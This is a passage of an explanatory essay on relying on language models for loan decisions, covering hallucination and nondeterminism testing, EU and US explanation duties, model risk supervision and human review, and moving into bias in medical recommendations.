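Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid it on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could answer a fixed list of questions and decline to answer any others. They disagree partly about definitions, because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination. For the bank, a system that declines to answer is far better than one that invents a missed payment.

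Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. The AA-Omniscience benchmark takes the questions that a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) lists rates of 28 percent for GLM-5.2, 86 percent for GPT-5.5 and 94 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a rate of 4.2 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon on a version of the benchmark updated in November. At that rate, a model that answered half the questions correctly would give wrong answers to about 2 percent of all questions. The low rate suggests that developers can remove much of the guessing.

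### Why test results expire

The bank may get different results next month even if nobody changes the model's parameters. One reason is the random choice of tokens. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token, should prevent this but often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the model Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

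Rounding can make a model give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Computers keep more digits than this, but the order of addition still affects the result. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and therefore the rest of the answer. The recommendation on a loan can thus depend on how many other people are using the server.

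Longer reasoning gives such differences more chances to occur. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran small models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed the variation.

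Thinking Machines Lab instead fixed the order of addition regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test, this raised the processing time from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in widely available software. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against forcing models to be deterministic, notes that new processors, drivers or software libraries can also change the results. Identical answers help an auditor reproduce a disputed decision, but they can hide how close it was. The model might refuse an applicant every time, even though a different rounding error would have changed her result.

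People cause larger changes. The bank may edit its prompt, which can create a bias that earlier tests didn't find, or the supplier may replace the model. The facts can change too. Full Fact found chatbots presenting outdated policies and figures as current.

### What to record and when to retest

For each test, the bank should keep enough information for someone else to repeat it:

- the exact model version, the full prompt, the temperature, and any filters or other software around the model
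- the test files, their source and date, and the correct answers with the names of the people who decided them
- the number of runs per file and every output, including errors and refusals to answer
- the processor type, batch size and number format, if the bank runs the model itself.

It should report the average and the spread over several runs, as Yuan and colleagues recommend for tests that use random sampling.

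The bank should repeat the full test whenever the model version, the prompt or the surrounding software changes. It should also retest when it starts serving a new kind of applicant or when complaints point to a weakness. Since suppliers don't always announce changes, the bank can run the same 200 files every day. If an update changes 2 percent of decisions, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one of the 200 decisions will change. The bank first has to measure how many decisions change on an ordinary day, or it will mistake random variation for an update.

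How reliable the model must be depends on who acts on its output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10 percent of tasks may still be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but not an acceptable replacement for that person.

### Trial evidence without a mechanism

Medicine offers an argument for trusting a model that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces inflammation, and researchers still debate how lithium treats bipolar disorder. A convincing mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often preceded sudden death. In a large trial, patients given one of two such drugs were more likely to die than those given a placebo. If a good trial is enough to justify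 a drug that nobody can explain, and can reveal harm that a plausible mechanism did not predict, it is hard to see why a bank should need to understand a model that has passed a good test.

Knowing a mechanism, however, justifies extending a result to new conditions. Because the kidneys remove lithium from the body, a doctor can predict without a trial that an ordinary dose may poison a patient with failing kidneys. She doesn't need to know how lithium affects mood. Partial knowledge can help with language models too. Once Thinking Machines Lab had traced the varying answers to batch size, it could conclude that servers with other kinds of processor would have the same problem. Nobody has even this much understanding of most of what a model does.

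Trial results also generalize less well for a language model than for a drug. A supplier may replace a model within months of the trial, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same. Similar patients usually respond to a drug in similar ways, but Kelly and colleagues found that models often fail on close variants of questions they can answer. Models are much faster to test, however. A bank can run thousands of files overnight, give the same file to two versions of the model and repeat the tests after each update, while a drug trial can take years.

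The comparison with medicine therefore supports using an unexplained model only for the kinds of cases the bank has tested, and only as long as it keeps testing. If the bank wants to move the model from personal loans to small-business loans, the old results aren't enough and it has to run a new test. Without knowing how the model works, the bank can't know which differences between the two kinds of application affect the model's output.

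## What the law requires to be explained

A bank that has tested its model thoroughly still owes people information about it. The European Union has some of the most detailed general rules, so suppose the bank in the loan case is subject to EU law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how the bank uses personal data, and the AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The GDPR can require a true account of how the bank used the applicant's data, and a convincing explanation from the model may not provide one. Neither law requires anyone to identify the parameters or activations that produced "Refuse".

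| Who receives the information | What they should receive | Must it include the internal cause? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bank, from its supplier | The system's purpose, accuracy and limits (AI Act, Article 13) | No |
| The loan officer | The means to interpret a recommendation and reject it (AI Act, Article 14) | No |
| The applicant, after an automated decision | How the bank used her data to reach the result (GDPR, Article 15) | No, but the account must be true |
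| The applicant, after a decision based on a high-risk system's output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act, Article 86) | No |
| An authority or court | Records and, in a dispute, trade secrets | No, though it may get to examine the model |

### When a recommendation counts as a decision

The applicant's right under Article 15 is strongest when Article 22 also applies. Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read it broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case.

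A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. The CJEU held that producing the score was itself a decision, because banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

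Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant ask for a person to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. It also can't base the decision on data that reveal her religious beliefs, unless she has explicitly consented to that use or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. The bank would therefore do well to remove the line about the place of worship before the model processes the file.

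In the loan case, an officer sees the model's recommendation before refusing the applicant, and the bank runs the model itself, whereas SCHUFA supplied scores to others. But the CJEU's reasoning suggests that the bank can't escape Article 22 by having an officer sign off on whatever the model recommends. The judgment sets no rate of agreement above which Article 22 applies, and frequent agreement doesn't prove that officers defer to the model, because a careful officer's decisions would often match a good model's recommendations anyway. The bank could test for deference by having officers judge some files before they see the recommendation. If they would have approved 30 applicants but refuse 28 of them after reading "Refuse", the model's recommendation is in effect the decision.

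### What the bank must tell the applicant

The leading case on what an explanation must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had weighted certain facts about her equally, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

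An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought the agency should disclose the customer's data, the agency's formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores it had produced by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that the customer could check this information.

The CJEU held instead that the customer had a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The agency had to describe, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company must give this explanation even when its system is complex.

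With a language model, the hard part is explaining what was "actually applied", because the explanation has to be faithful as well as readable. "Equal weighting" was readable, but it didn't seem to match the assessment that led to the refusal, and the CJEU required the agency to explain any difference. A bank that only forwards the model's sentence about the debt-to-income ratio takes a similar risk, because a model's stated reasons can omit a factor that changed the result.

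The judgment also requires that the applicant be able to understand which of her personal data the bank used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she should understand how the bank used them. This is simple to explain for a scorecard with twelve inputs. But a language model processes every token of the application, including many that make no difference to the result, so she would learn very little from a list of everything it received. The bank would have to test which facts affected the result.

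A company also can't refuse an explanation merely by citing trade secrets. If it believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. In the loan case, this procedure could give a judge access to the supplier's parameters, but an expert still couldn't determine the reason for the decision from them.

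### The dispute over whether the right exists

Legal scholars disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it doesn't. The regulation mentions a right to an explanation of an individual decision only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not binding on its own. They read Article 15 as requiring only a general description of how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that Article 15 requires "meaningful information" about a system's logic, and that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights.

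In 2025 the CJEU reasoned much as Selbst and Powles had. It used recital 71 to interpret Article 15 because people can't effectively contest a decision if they can't understand the reasons for it. This largely settles the argument over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that fall under Article 22. If a loan officer really makes the decision herself, however, the applicant may have no such right under the GDPR.

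### Counterfactual statements as reasons

Wachter and Mittelstadt, this time with Chris Russell, also proposed a form of explanation that doesn't require anyone to look inside the model. The company tells the applicant what small change to her data would have led to a different result, for example "with a lower debt ratio you would have been approved". To find that change, it looks for an altered application x′ that minimises

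$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{m_k}$$

Here x is the real application, f is the model's output, y′ is the output the applicant wanted, and λ sets how heavily missing y′ counts. The sum measures how far the altered application is from the real one, with the difference in each fact k scaled by m_k, which is how much that fact typically varies among applicants.

In a case about credit scoring, the CJEU said it could be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, but it left that assessment to the Viennese court.

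Counterfactual statements depend on choices that the applicant never sees. Suppose she would have been approved with either a debt-to-income ratio of 35 percent instead of 41 or an income of $64,000 instead of $52,000. The bank divides each change by the amount that figure typically varies, and cites the one with the smaller result. If ratios typically vary by 8 points and incomes by $12,000, the results are 0.75 and 1, so the bank would cite the ratio. If ratios vary by only 5 points, the result for the ratio becomes 1.2 and the bank would cite her income.

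Raising her income would also change her debt-to-income ratio. Her debt payments come to $21,320 a year, which would be only 33 percent of $64,000. If the bank raises the income in the file and leaves the ratio at 41 percent, the file describes someone who pays $4,920 a year more on debt than she does. Solon Barocas, Selbst and Manish Raghavan made a related objection in 2020, pointing out that changes to the facts in a file don't always correspond to things people can do.

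A true counterfactual can also mislead by leaving something out. If either a ratio of 35 percent or deleting the place of worship would have led to approval, a bank that mentions only the ratio tells the truth but conceals the fact that matters most for a discrimination claim. I would be surprised if a court that insists on the principles "actually applied" accepted this, though the judgment doesn't address the point.

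With a language model, the bank should also run each version many times. If the model approves the original in 27 of 100 runs and the version with the lower ratio in 81, the bank can honestly write that the lower ratio would probably have led to approval. It could add that she would need to cut her debt payments by about $260 a month to reach that ratio on her present income. She could then check the explanation and act on it. Such a letter seems a reasonable way to meet the duty if the bank has tested the other facts in her file and discloses any that mattered, even though nobody has found the internal cause.

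### What the AI Act adds

*Recital 72* of the AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, presents the Act's transparency rules as a response to the opacity and complexity of some AI systems. The rules require less than this might suggest. In the current text published by the European Commission, *Article 13* requires suppliers to give customers instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The instructions must also include the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate", and information that helps to explain its output "where applicable". A supplier whose model can't provide such an explanation could argue that this last requirement doesn't apply, but it would still have to make the system transparent enough for customers to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

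*Article 14* covers human oversight. The supplier must provide the system in a form that lets a loan officer understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. None of this requires seeing the model's internal computation. A record of how often "Refuse" has been wrong for seasonal workers would probably help the officer more than an attribution graph.

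Article 86 lets the applicant ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that a company makes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so it can apply even when a person makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already give her this right, so it is most useful where Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply.

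The "main elements of the decision" might be the bank's reasons rather than the model's. If the officer applied a written policy to refuse anyone with a ratio above 40 percent, the bank could cite that policy and say that the model had recommended refusal. The applicant still wouldn't know why the model recommended it. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. On that reading, the bank would have to reveal more if the officer had relied on the model.

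The bank's credit model is still high-risk under the EU AI Act when a loan officer is involved. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act. According to Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to this classification. A system that performs only a narrow or preparatory task can be exempt unless it profiles people, as a model that evaluates a person's creditworthiness does.

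### When the duties apply

The European Parliament and Council postponed many of these duties in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including credit. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

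A bank may have even longer to comply, because the high-risk rules will cover a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Suppliers often replace the underlying model, which would probably count as such a change. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design of their systems doesn't change.

It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. Austria's Sozialministerium (2025), the ministry responsible for consumer protection, had told consumers that it would apply from 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules that the Omnibus postponed are in Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so an applicant could argue that she already has the right to an explanation. The bank could reply that the rules classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so no system counts as high-risk yet. Both readings are plausible,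 but a bank that can give the explanation has little reason to wait for a court to choose between them.

The GDPR duties apply now. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August 2026, according to Kowalski.

### Records for an authority

Under the GDPR, the bank must be able to show that it complies, and a data protection authority can demand all the information it needs to check. Once the postponed duties apply, Article 26 of the AI Act will also require the bank to keep the system's logs for at least six months and to inform people subject to AI-assisted decisions. Six months may be too short, because an applicant might complain later. Nobody can rerun her case without the prompt, the model version and the full output.

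The Omnibus lets the EU's AI Office order the companies it supervises to give access to their AI systems and explain them. National bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documentation through the authorities that supervise the AI market. In practice, an investigator will mostly receive test results, logs and descriptions of how the company uses the model.

The Omnibus also makes bias testing easier. Testing real applications for religious bias requires data about religion, which the GDPR restricts. Companies that supply or use any AI system may now process such data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and they follow safeguards such as deleting the data afterwards.

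### State laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 15, although lending law requires reasons for a refusal. Some states have written broader rules. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, required companies that used a high-risk system in deciding against someone to state the principal reasons for the decision, how much the system contributed and what kinds of data it processed. The person could also correct wrong data and appeal. Stating the principal reasons requires much less than identifying what inside the model caused the decision. The legislature postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect, so it is worth checking the current text before relying on these provisions.

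California's privacy agency completed rules in 2025 for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Businesses that use it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply, and must then give people who ask an explanation of the system's logic and how it affected them. The rules would not apply to a bank if a loan officer really made the decision. Much of a loan file would be exempt anyway, because California's privacy law excludes personal information that a federal financial privacy law covers.

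In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, so companies operating in a state still have to follow its AI laws unless Congress or a court overrides them.

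## Credit and banking

If the bank in the loan case is American, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires it to tell the applicant why it refused her, whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a language model made the decision. The Act also forbids the bank from counting her religion against her. Bank supervisors check separately whether lenders' models work, but their main guidance on the subject has excluded language models since April 2026.

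### The reasons a lender must give

Lenders call the letter of refusal an adverse action notice. Regulation B, which implements the Act, normally gives the bank 30 days to send it after receiving a complete application. The bank can state its reasons in the letter or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. It isn't enough to write that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the bank's internal standards.

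Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the bank considered. The bank can't omit a principal reason, even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "time in current job" would be an acceptable reason on its own.

For a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each fact, the commentary describes two ways to find the principal reasons. The bank can compare the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. With invented numbers, the two methods give different results:

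| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 20 | 35 | 15 | 40 | 20 |
| Missed payments | 15 | 25 | 10 | 34 | 19 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 22 | 12 | 19 | 9 |

A notice with two reasons would list her debt ratio and her time in the job under the first method, and her debt ratio and missed payments under the second. The commentary allows both methods, so even a scorecard that anyone can read has no single set of principal reasons. But both methods compare points from the calculation that produced the decision, and a language model has no such points.

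The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In the 2022 circular, the CFPB rejected the excuse that a model is too complicated to understand. It also warned that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, and that a lender must be able to check their accuracy.

The 2023 circular dealt with vague reasons for credit decisions. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) describes the circular's example of a lender that lowers a customer's credit limit because of where she shops or what she buys. Giving "purchasing history" as the reason would probably be too vague. The lender must be specific even if the real reason would surprise her. DS News explains that the lender also can't pick the closest item from a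 checklist of sample reasons if that item doesn't reflect the actual reason.

The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone citing the circulars should check their current status. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B and doesn't depend on the circulars.

In the loan case, the model's own explanation closely matches two reasons on the CFPB's sample form. "Excessive obligations in relation to income" covers the debt ratio, and "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" covers the missed payments. But if the line about the place of worship changed the decision, a notice giving only those two reasons would be false. In an accurate notice, the bank would be admitting to religious discrimination, so it needs to find any such influence before it uses the model to make decisions.

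Attribution scores are better evidence than the model's own explanation, but they aren't guaranteed to identify the true reason. Their ranking of factors can depend on the method and on what the bank substitutes for a missing fact.

CFPB examiners have found lenders that hadn't done enough to check how they chose the reasons they gave for a scoring model's refusals. According to LexBlog, the examiners told them to test and validate their methods. One way to do this is to take files that the model reliably approves, add one serious defect to each, such as a debt ratio of 55 percent, and keep 200 that the model now refuses. If the refusal notices name the added defect in 170 of those files, the method fails 15 percent of the time, even if every notice looks reasonable. Real files will probably be harder, because they often contain several weaknesses.

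A bank can avoid much of the problem by using the language model only to extract the income, debts and missed payments from the applicant's documents, and using a scorecard to make the decision. The principal reasons would then come from the scorecard, and a person could check the extracted figures against the documents. The bank would lose whatever the model might have learned from the rest of the text, but the scorecard would also not receive the applicant's place of worship, which appears there.

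### Discrimination that nobody intended

Since 21 July 2026, a CFPB rule has stated that ECOA doesn't cover disparate impact. Regulation B had recognised such claims since the 1970s.

The CFPB starts from the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, religion and other traits. When the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under some other civil rights laws, it relied partly on phrases about effects, such as employment law's ban on practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status because of a protected trait. ECOA contains no such phrase. Supporters of the change also worry that lenders who fear liability for unequal results will set different standards for different groups to even out the results.

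Opponents note that when Congress expanded ECOA in 1976, a Senate committee report endorsed the effects test that courts were then applying to employment. They also object that intent is hard to prove. This objection is especially strong for language models, because a model can disadvantage a group without anyone having written a rule that does so, and there may be no memo or line of code for a claimant to find.

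In the earlier example, a bank's model refuses applications with several grammatical mistakes, which 20 percent of immigrants and 5 percent of other applicants make. If the bank approves 60 percent of the remaining applicants in each group, it approves 48 percent of immigrants and 57 percent of the others. Under the old rule, an immigrant could have challenged the practice and won by showing that a less discriminatory one would serve the bank's purpose equally well. The bank could, for instance, run a grammar checker over every application before the model processes it. CFPB examiners used to press lenders to look for such alternatives. Under the new rule, the applicant would have to show that the bank intended to treat immigrants worse.

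Lenders still can't use a neutral-looking fact as a deliberate stand-in for a protected trait. The law is less clear when a model infers religion from volunteer work without being designed to. If a bank's own counterfactual test shows that the model treats religious volunteers worse, and the bank keeps using it, the bank will find it hard to deny intent. Some of the loan experiments described earlier found effects of religion, and others found effects of formal English. The new rule matters mainly for the effects of formal English.

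A court could still disagree with the CFPB, because federal judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of a law since 2024. But ECOA protects a lender that follows a CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. An applicant refused credit in the meantime might therefore receive nothing, even if the court accepts their legal argument.

Other laws still allow disparate impact claims. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act does, if the claimant can show that a particular policy caused the disparity. That Act covers mortgages and home-improvement loans, but not ordinary personal loans.

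State laws on disparate impact vary. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest after alleging that its AI underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. One of the disputed inputs was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. Under Texas's AI law, by contrast, disparate impact alone doesn't prove an intent to discriminate. A lender that operates nationally or offers mortgages therefore still has good reason to test for disparate impact.

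### What model validators look for

Model risk management is how a bank validates, documents and monitors its models. From 2011 to 2026, the main US guidance was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. In it, the Federal Reserve asked for "effective challenge", meaning a search for the model's faults by competent people who hadn't built it and had enough influence to get it changed. State of AI, a reference site, lists the three parts of validation as conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. Each is difficult to apply to a language model.

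A validator assesses a model's conceptual soundness by examining the theory and assumptions behind it. The developer of a scorecard can defend the assumption that people who have missed payments are more likely to miss them again. Nobody made such an assumption when training a general language model, and the supplier may keep the training data secret.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. If a scorecard predicts that 4 percent of approved borrowers will default, the bank can later count how many did. A language model that answers "refuse" gives no numerical prediction to check, and the bank can't observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The second problem affects every credit model, but a scorecard at least produces a forecast for the borrowers it accepts.

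Banks traditionally reviewed their models once a year. A supplier may replace a language model several times in that period, and even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same file.

The agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation. It is more flexible about conceptual soundness, noting that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may sometimes be more practical than evaluating a theory. For a model bought from a supplier, sound practice includes understanding its design and development data, even though the supplier may withhold some details.

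A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's ordinary risk management should determine the controls for these systems. A bank would therefore have detailed guidance on validating a conventional scorecard, but almost none on validating a language model that made credit decisions. If the language model only extracted figures for the scorecard, SR 26-2 would apply to the scorecard but not to the extraction.

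SR 26-2 isn't binding even for the models it covers, so the difference is smaller than it first appears. A bank that ignores it won't face supervisory criticism for that alone, though it may if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The agencies also expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

At the same time, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew several older documents, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The same document also announced that the agencies would ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

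American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, argues that the OCC was right to remove a framework that didn't fit language models but wrong to put nothing in its place. Examiners would still ask how a bank tests and challenges such a model. The article also notes that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, though it was labeled guidance, so banks have some reason to take documents seriously even when supervisors call them optional.

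### What examiners now ask

Federal examiners were asking about AI before they had a framework for it. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending. They also asked how banks dealt with suppliers and whether the banks had "kill switches" to turn a system off.

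State supervisors published their framework first. On 16 September 2026, Targeted News Service carried the Conference of State Bank Supervisors' announcement of a resource for examining state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank lenders. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the resource contains questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners, and that state agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks. *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026) notes that the resource covers generative AI, unlike SR 26-2. Banks can also use it to see what examiners may ask for.

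The OCC followed on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. "Super intelligence" is a recent executive order's term for what the government used to call artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, and the uses it covers include credit decisions. The OCC prepared the document with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it. James M. Gallagher, the chief national bank examiner, signed the bulletin (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026).

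It creates no requirements or expectations for banks, and most of its suggestions use the word "may". A bank may document what a system is and is not for, which data it can use, what actions it can take and when a person must step in. The bank in the loan case could include the limits of use that it set after its reliability tests. A bank may update this record after every material change.

The OCC's framework sets no pass mark for testing. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the appropriate range, rigour, frequency and independence of tests may depend on how important the use is. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Risk depends more on the consequences of a failure than on how advanced the system is. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments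 may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By that standard, a model that recommends refusing loans should receive close attention.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework doesn't address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group also says the framework neglects the responsibility of boards and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate risk category.

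Some of this criticism is fair. The framework tells examiners that banks don't need a separate risk appetite for AI (a stated limit on how much AI risk they will accept), though it suggests that boards may set one. But it gives boards and senior managers a role, acknowledges that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, and states that using AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations. Better Markets wants a guaranteed explanation for every refusal that involves AI, which Regulation B already largely provides on paper. The independent audits of lending models that Better Markets also calls for would add more, because they could show whether the explanations are true.

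Credit unions have less guidance on model risk. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that their federal regulator's guidance is limited in scope and detail.

### Canada and the question of explainability

Canada has kept AI within its general rules on model risk. In July, Friesen (2026) reported in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that banks and insurers had less than a year to show regulators how their AI makes decisions. The new guideline, E-23, takes effect on 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning, so it covers language models. A Canadian bank that uses one will have to list it in an inventory, rate its risk and manage it from development to retirement.

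This approach only works if supervisors decide how much explanation is enough. Fernando Pérez-Cruz and colleagues address this in *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from an institute of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They note that techniques for explaining complex models can be inaccurate or unstable, and that the field has no accepted measure of a good explanation. Supervisors who insist on full explainability could rule out models that perform better. The paper therefore suggests that supervisors accept less explainability in return for better performance if the bank manages the remaining risk, and that they consider tighter limits on models that banks use to calculate the capital they must hold.

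That compromise is reasonable for a bank, which bears much of the cost of its errors. It works less well for a refused applicant, who gains nothing from the model's better average performance and still has a legal right to accurate reasons for the refusal.

Some people in banking hope to explain language models by studying their internal activations and circuits. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater of Barclays applied these methods to sentiment analysis, trading strategies, bias and hallucination detection, and presented them as a way to change a model's behaviour as well as observe it. A validator could use them to look for signs of a protected trait. But altering a feature doesn't prove that it caused a past credit refusal, so the result couldn't support an adverse action notice on its own.

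### Can a loan officer catch the errors?

Banks often respond to doubts about a model by putting a person in charge of the final decision. The OCC's framework distinguishes a person who approves each output before the bank uses it from one who monitors the system and can intervene. The person monitoring the system needs the authority and the practical ability to intervene. The amount of human involvement may depend on the number of decisions as well as their consequences.

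Review can fail when an officer has too many decisions to check. An officer who spends two minutes on each of 200 recommendations a day needs six hours and forty minutes. If the model is wrong 3 percent of the time, six of those recommendations are mistakes, each with a plausible reason. Two minutes may be enough to confirm that the debt ratio is 41 percent, but the officer can't see from the file that the place of worship changed the recommendation.

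The bank can measure how well the review catches errors by adding invented files with deliberately wrong recommendations to the officers' queue. If the officers correct 12 out of 20, and real errors are equally easy to spot, the review would reduce the error rate from 3 percent to 1.2 percent. The bank should also count how often officers overturn correct recommendations. Neither check is likely to reveal a small bias, because each biased decision can look defensible on its own.

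## Healthcare

A doctor needs grounds to accept or override a model's advice about the patient in front of her. Suppose a man arrives at an emergency department with chest pain, and a language model recommends sending him home because his heart tracing is normal. The doctor knows that a tracing can look normal early in a heart attack, so she overrides the advice and orders a blood test. The stated reason helps her even if she doesn't know which activations produced the recommendation, and even if the reason doesn't reflect how the model reached it. But it wouldn't help her notice a different fault, such as a model recommending the blood test more readily for wealthy patients.

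### Advice that changes with the patient's background

In an April 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Mahmud Omar and colleagues looked for faults of that kind. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real and half invented. Each case came in 32 versions with identical medical details. One version had no demographic label, and the others had labels such as Black, homeless or high-income. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations on urgency, tests, treatment and mental health evaluation, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The researchers compared these recommendations with doctors' judgments and with each model's answers to the unlabeled version.

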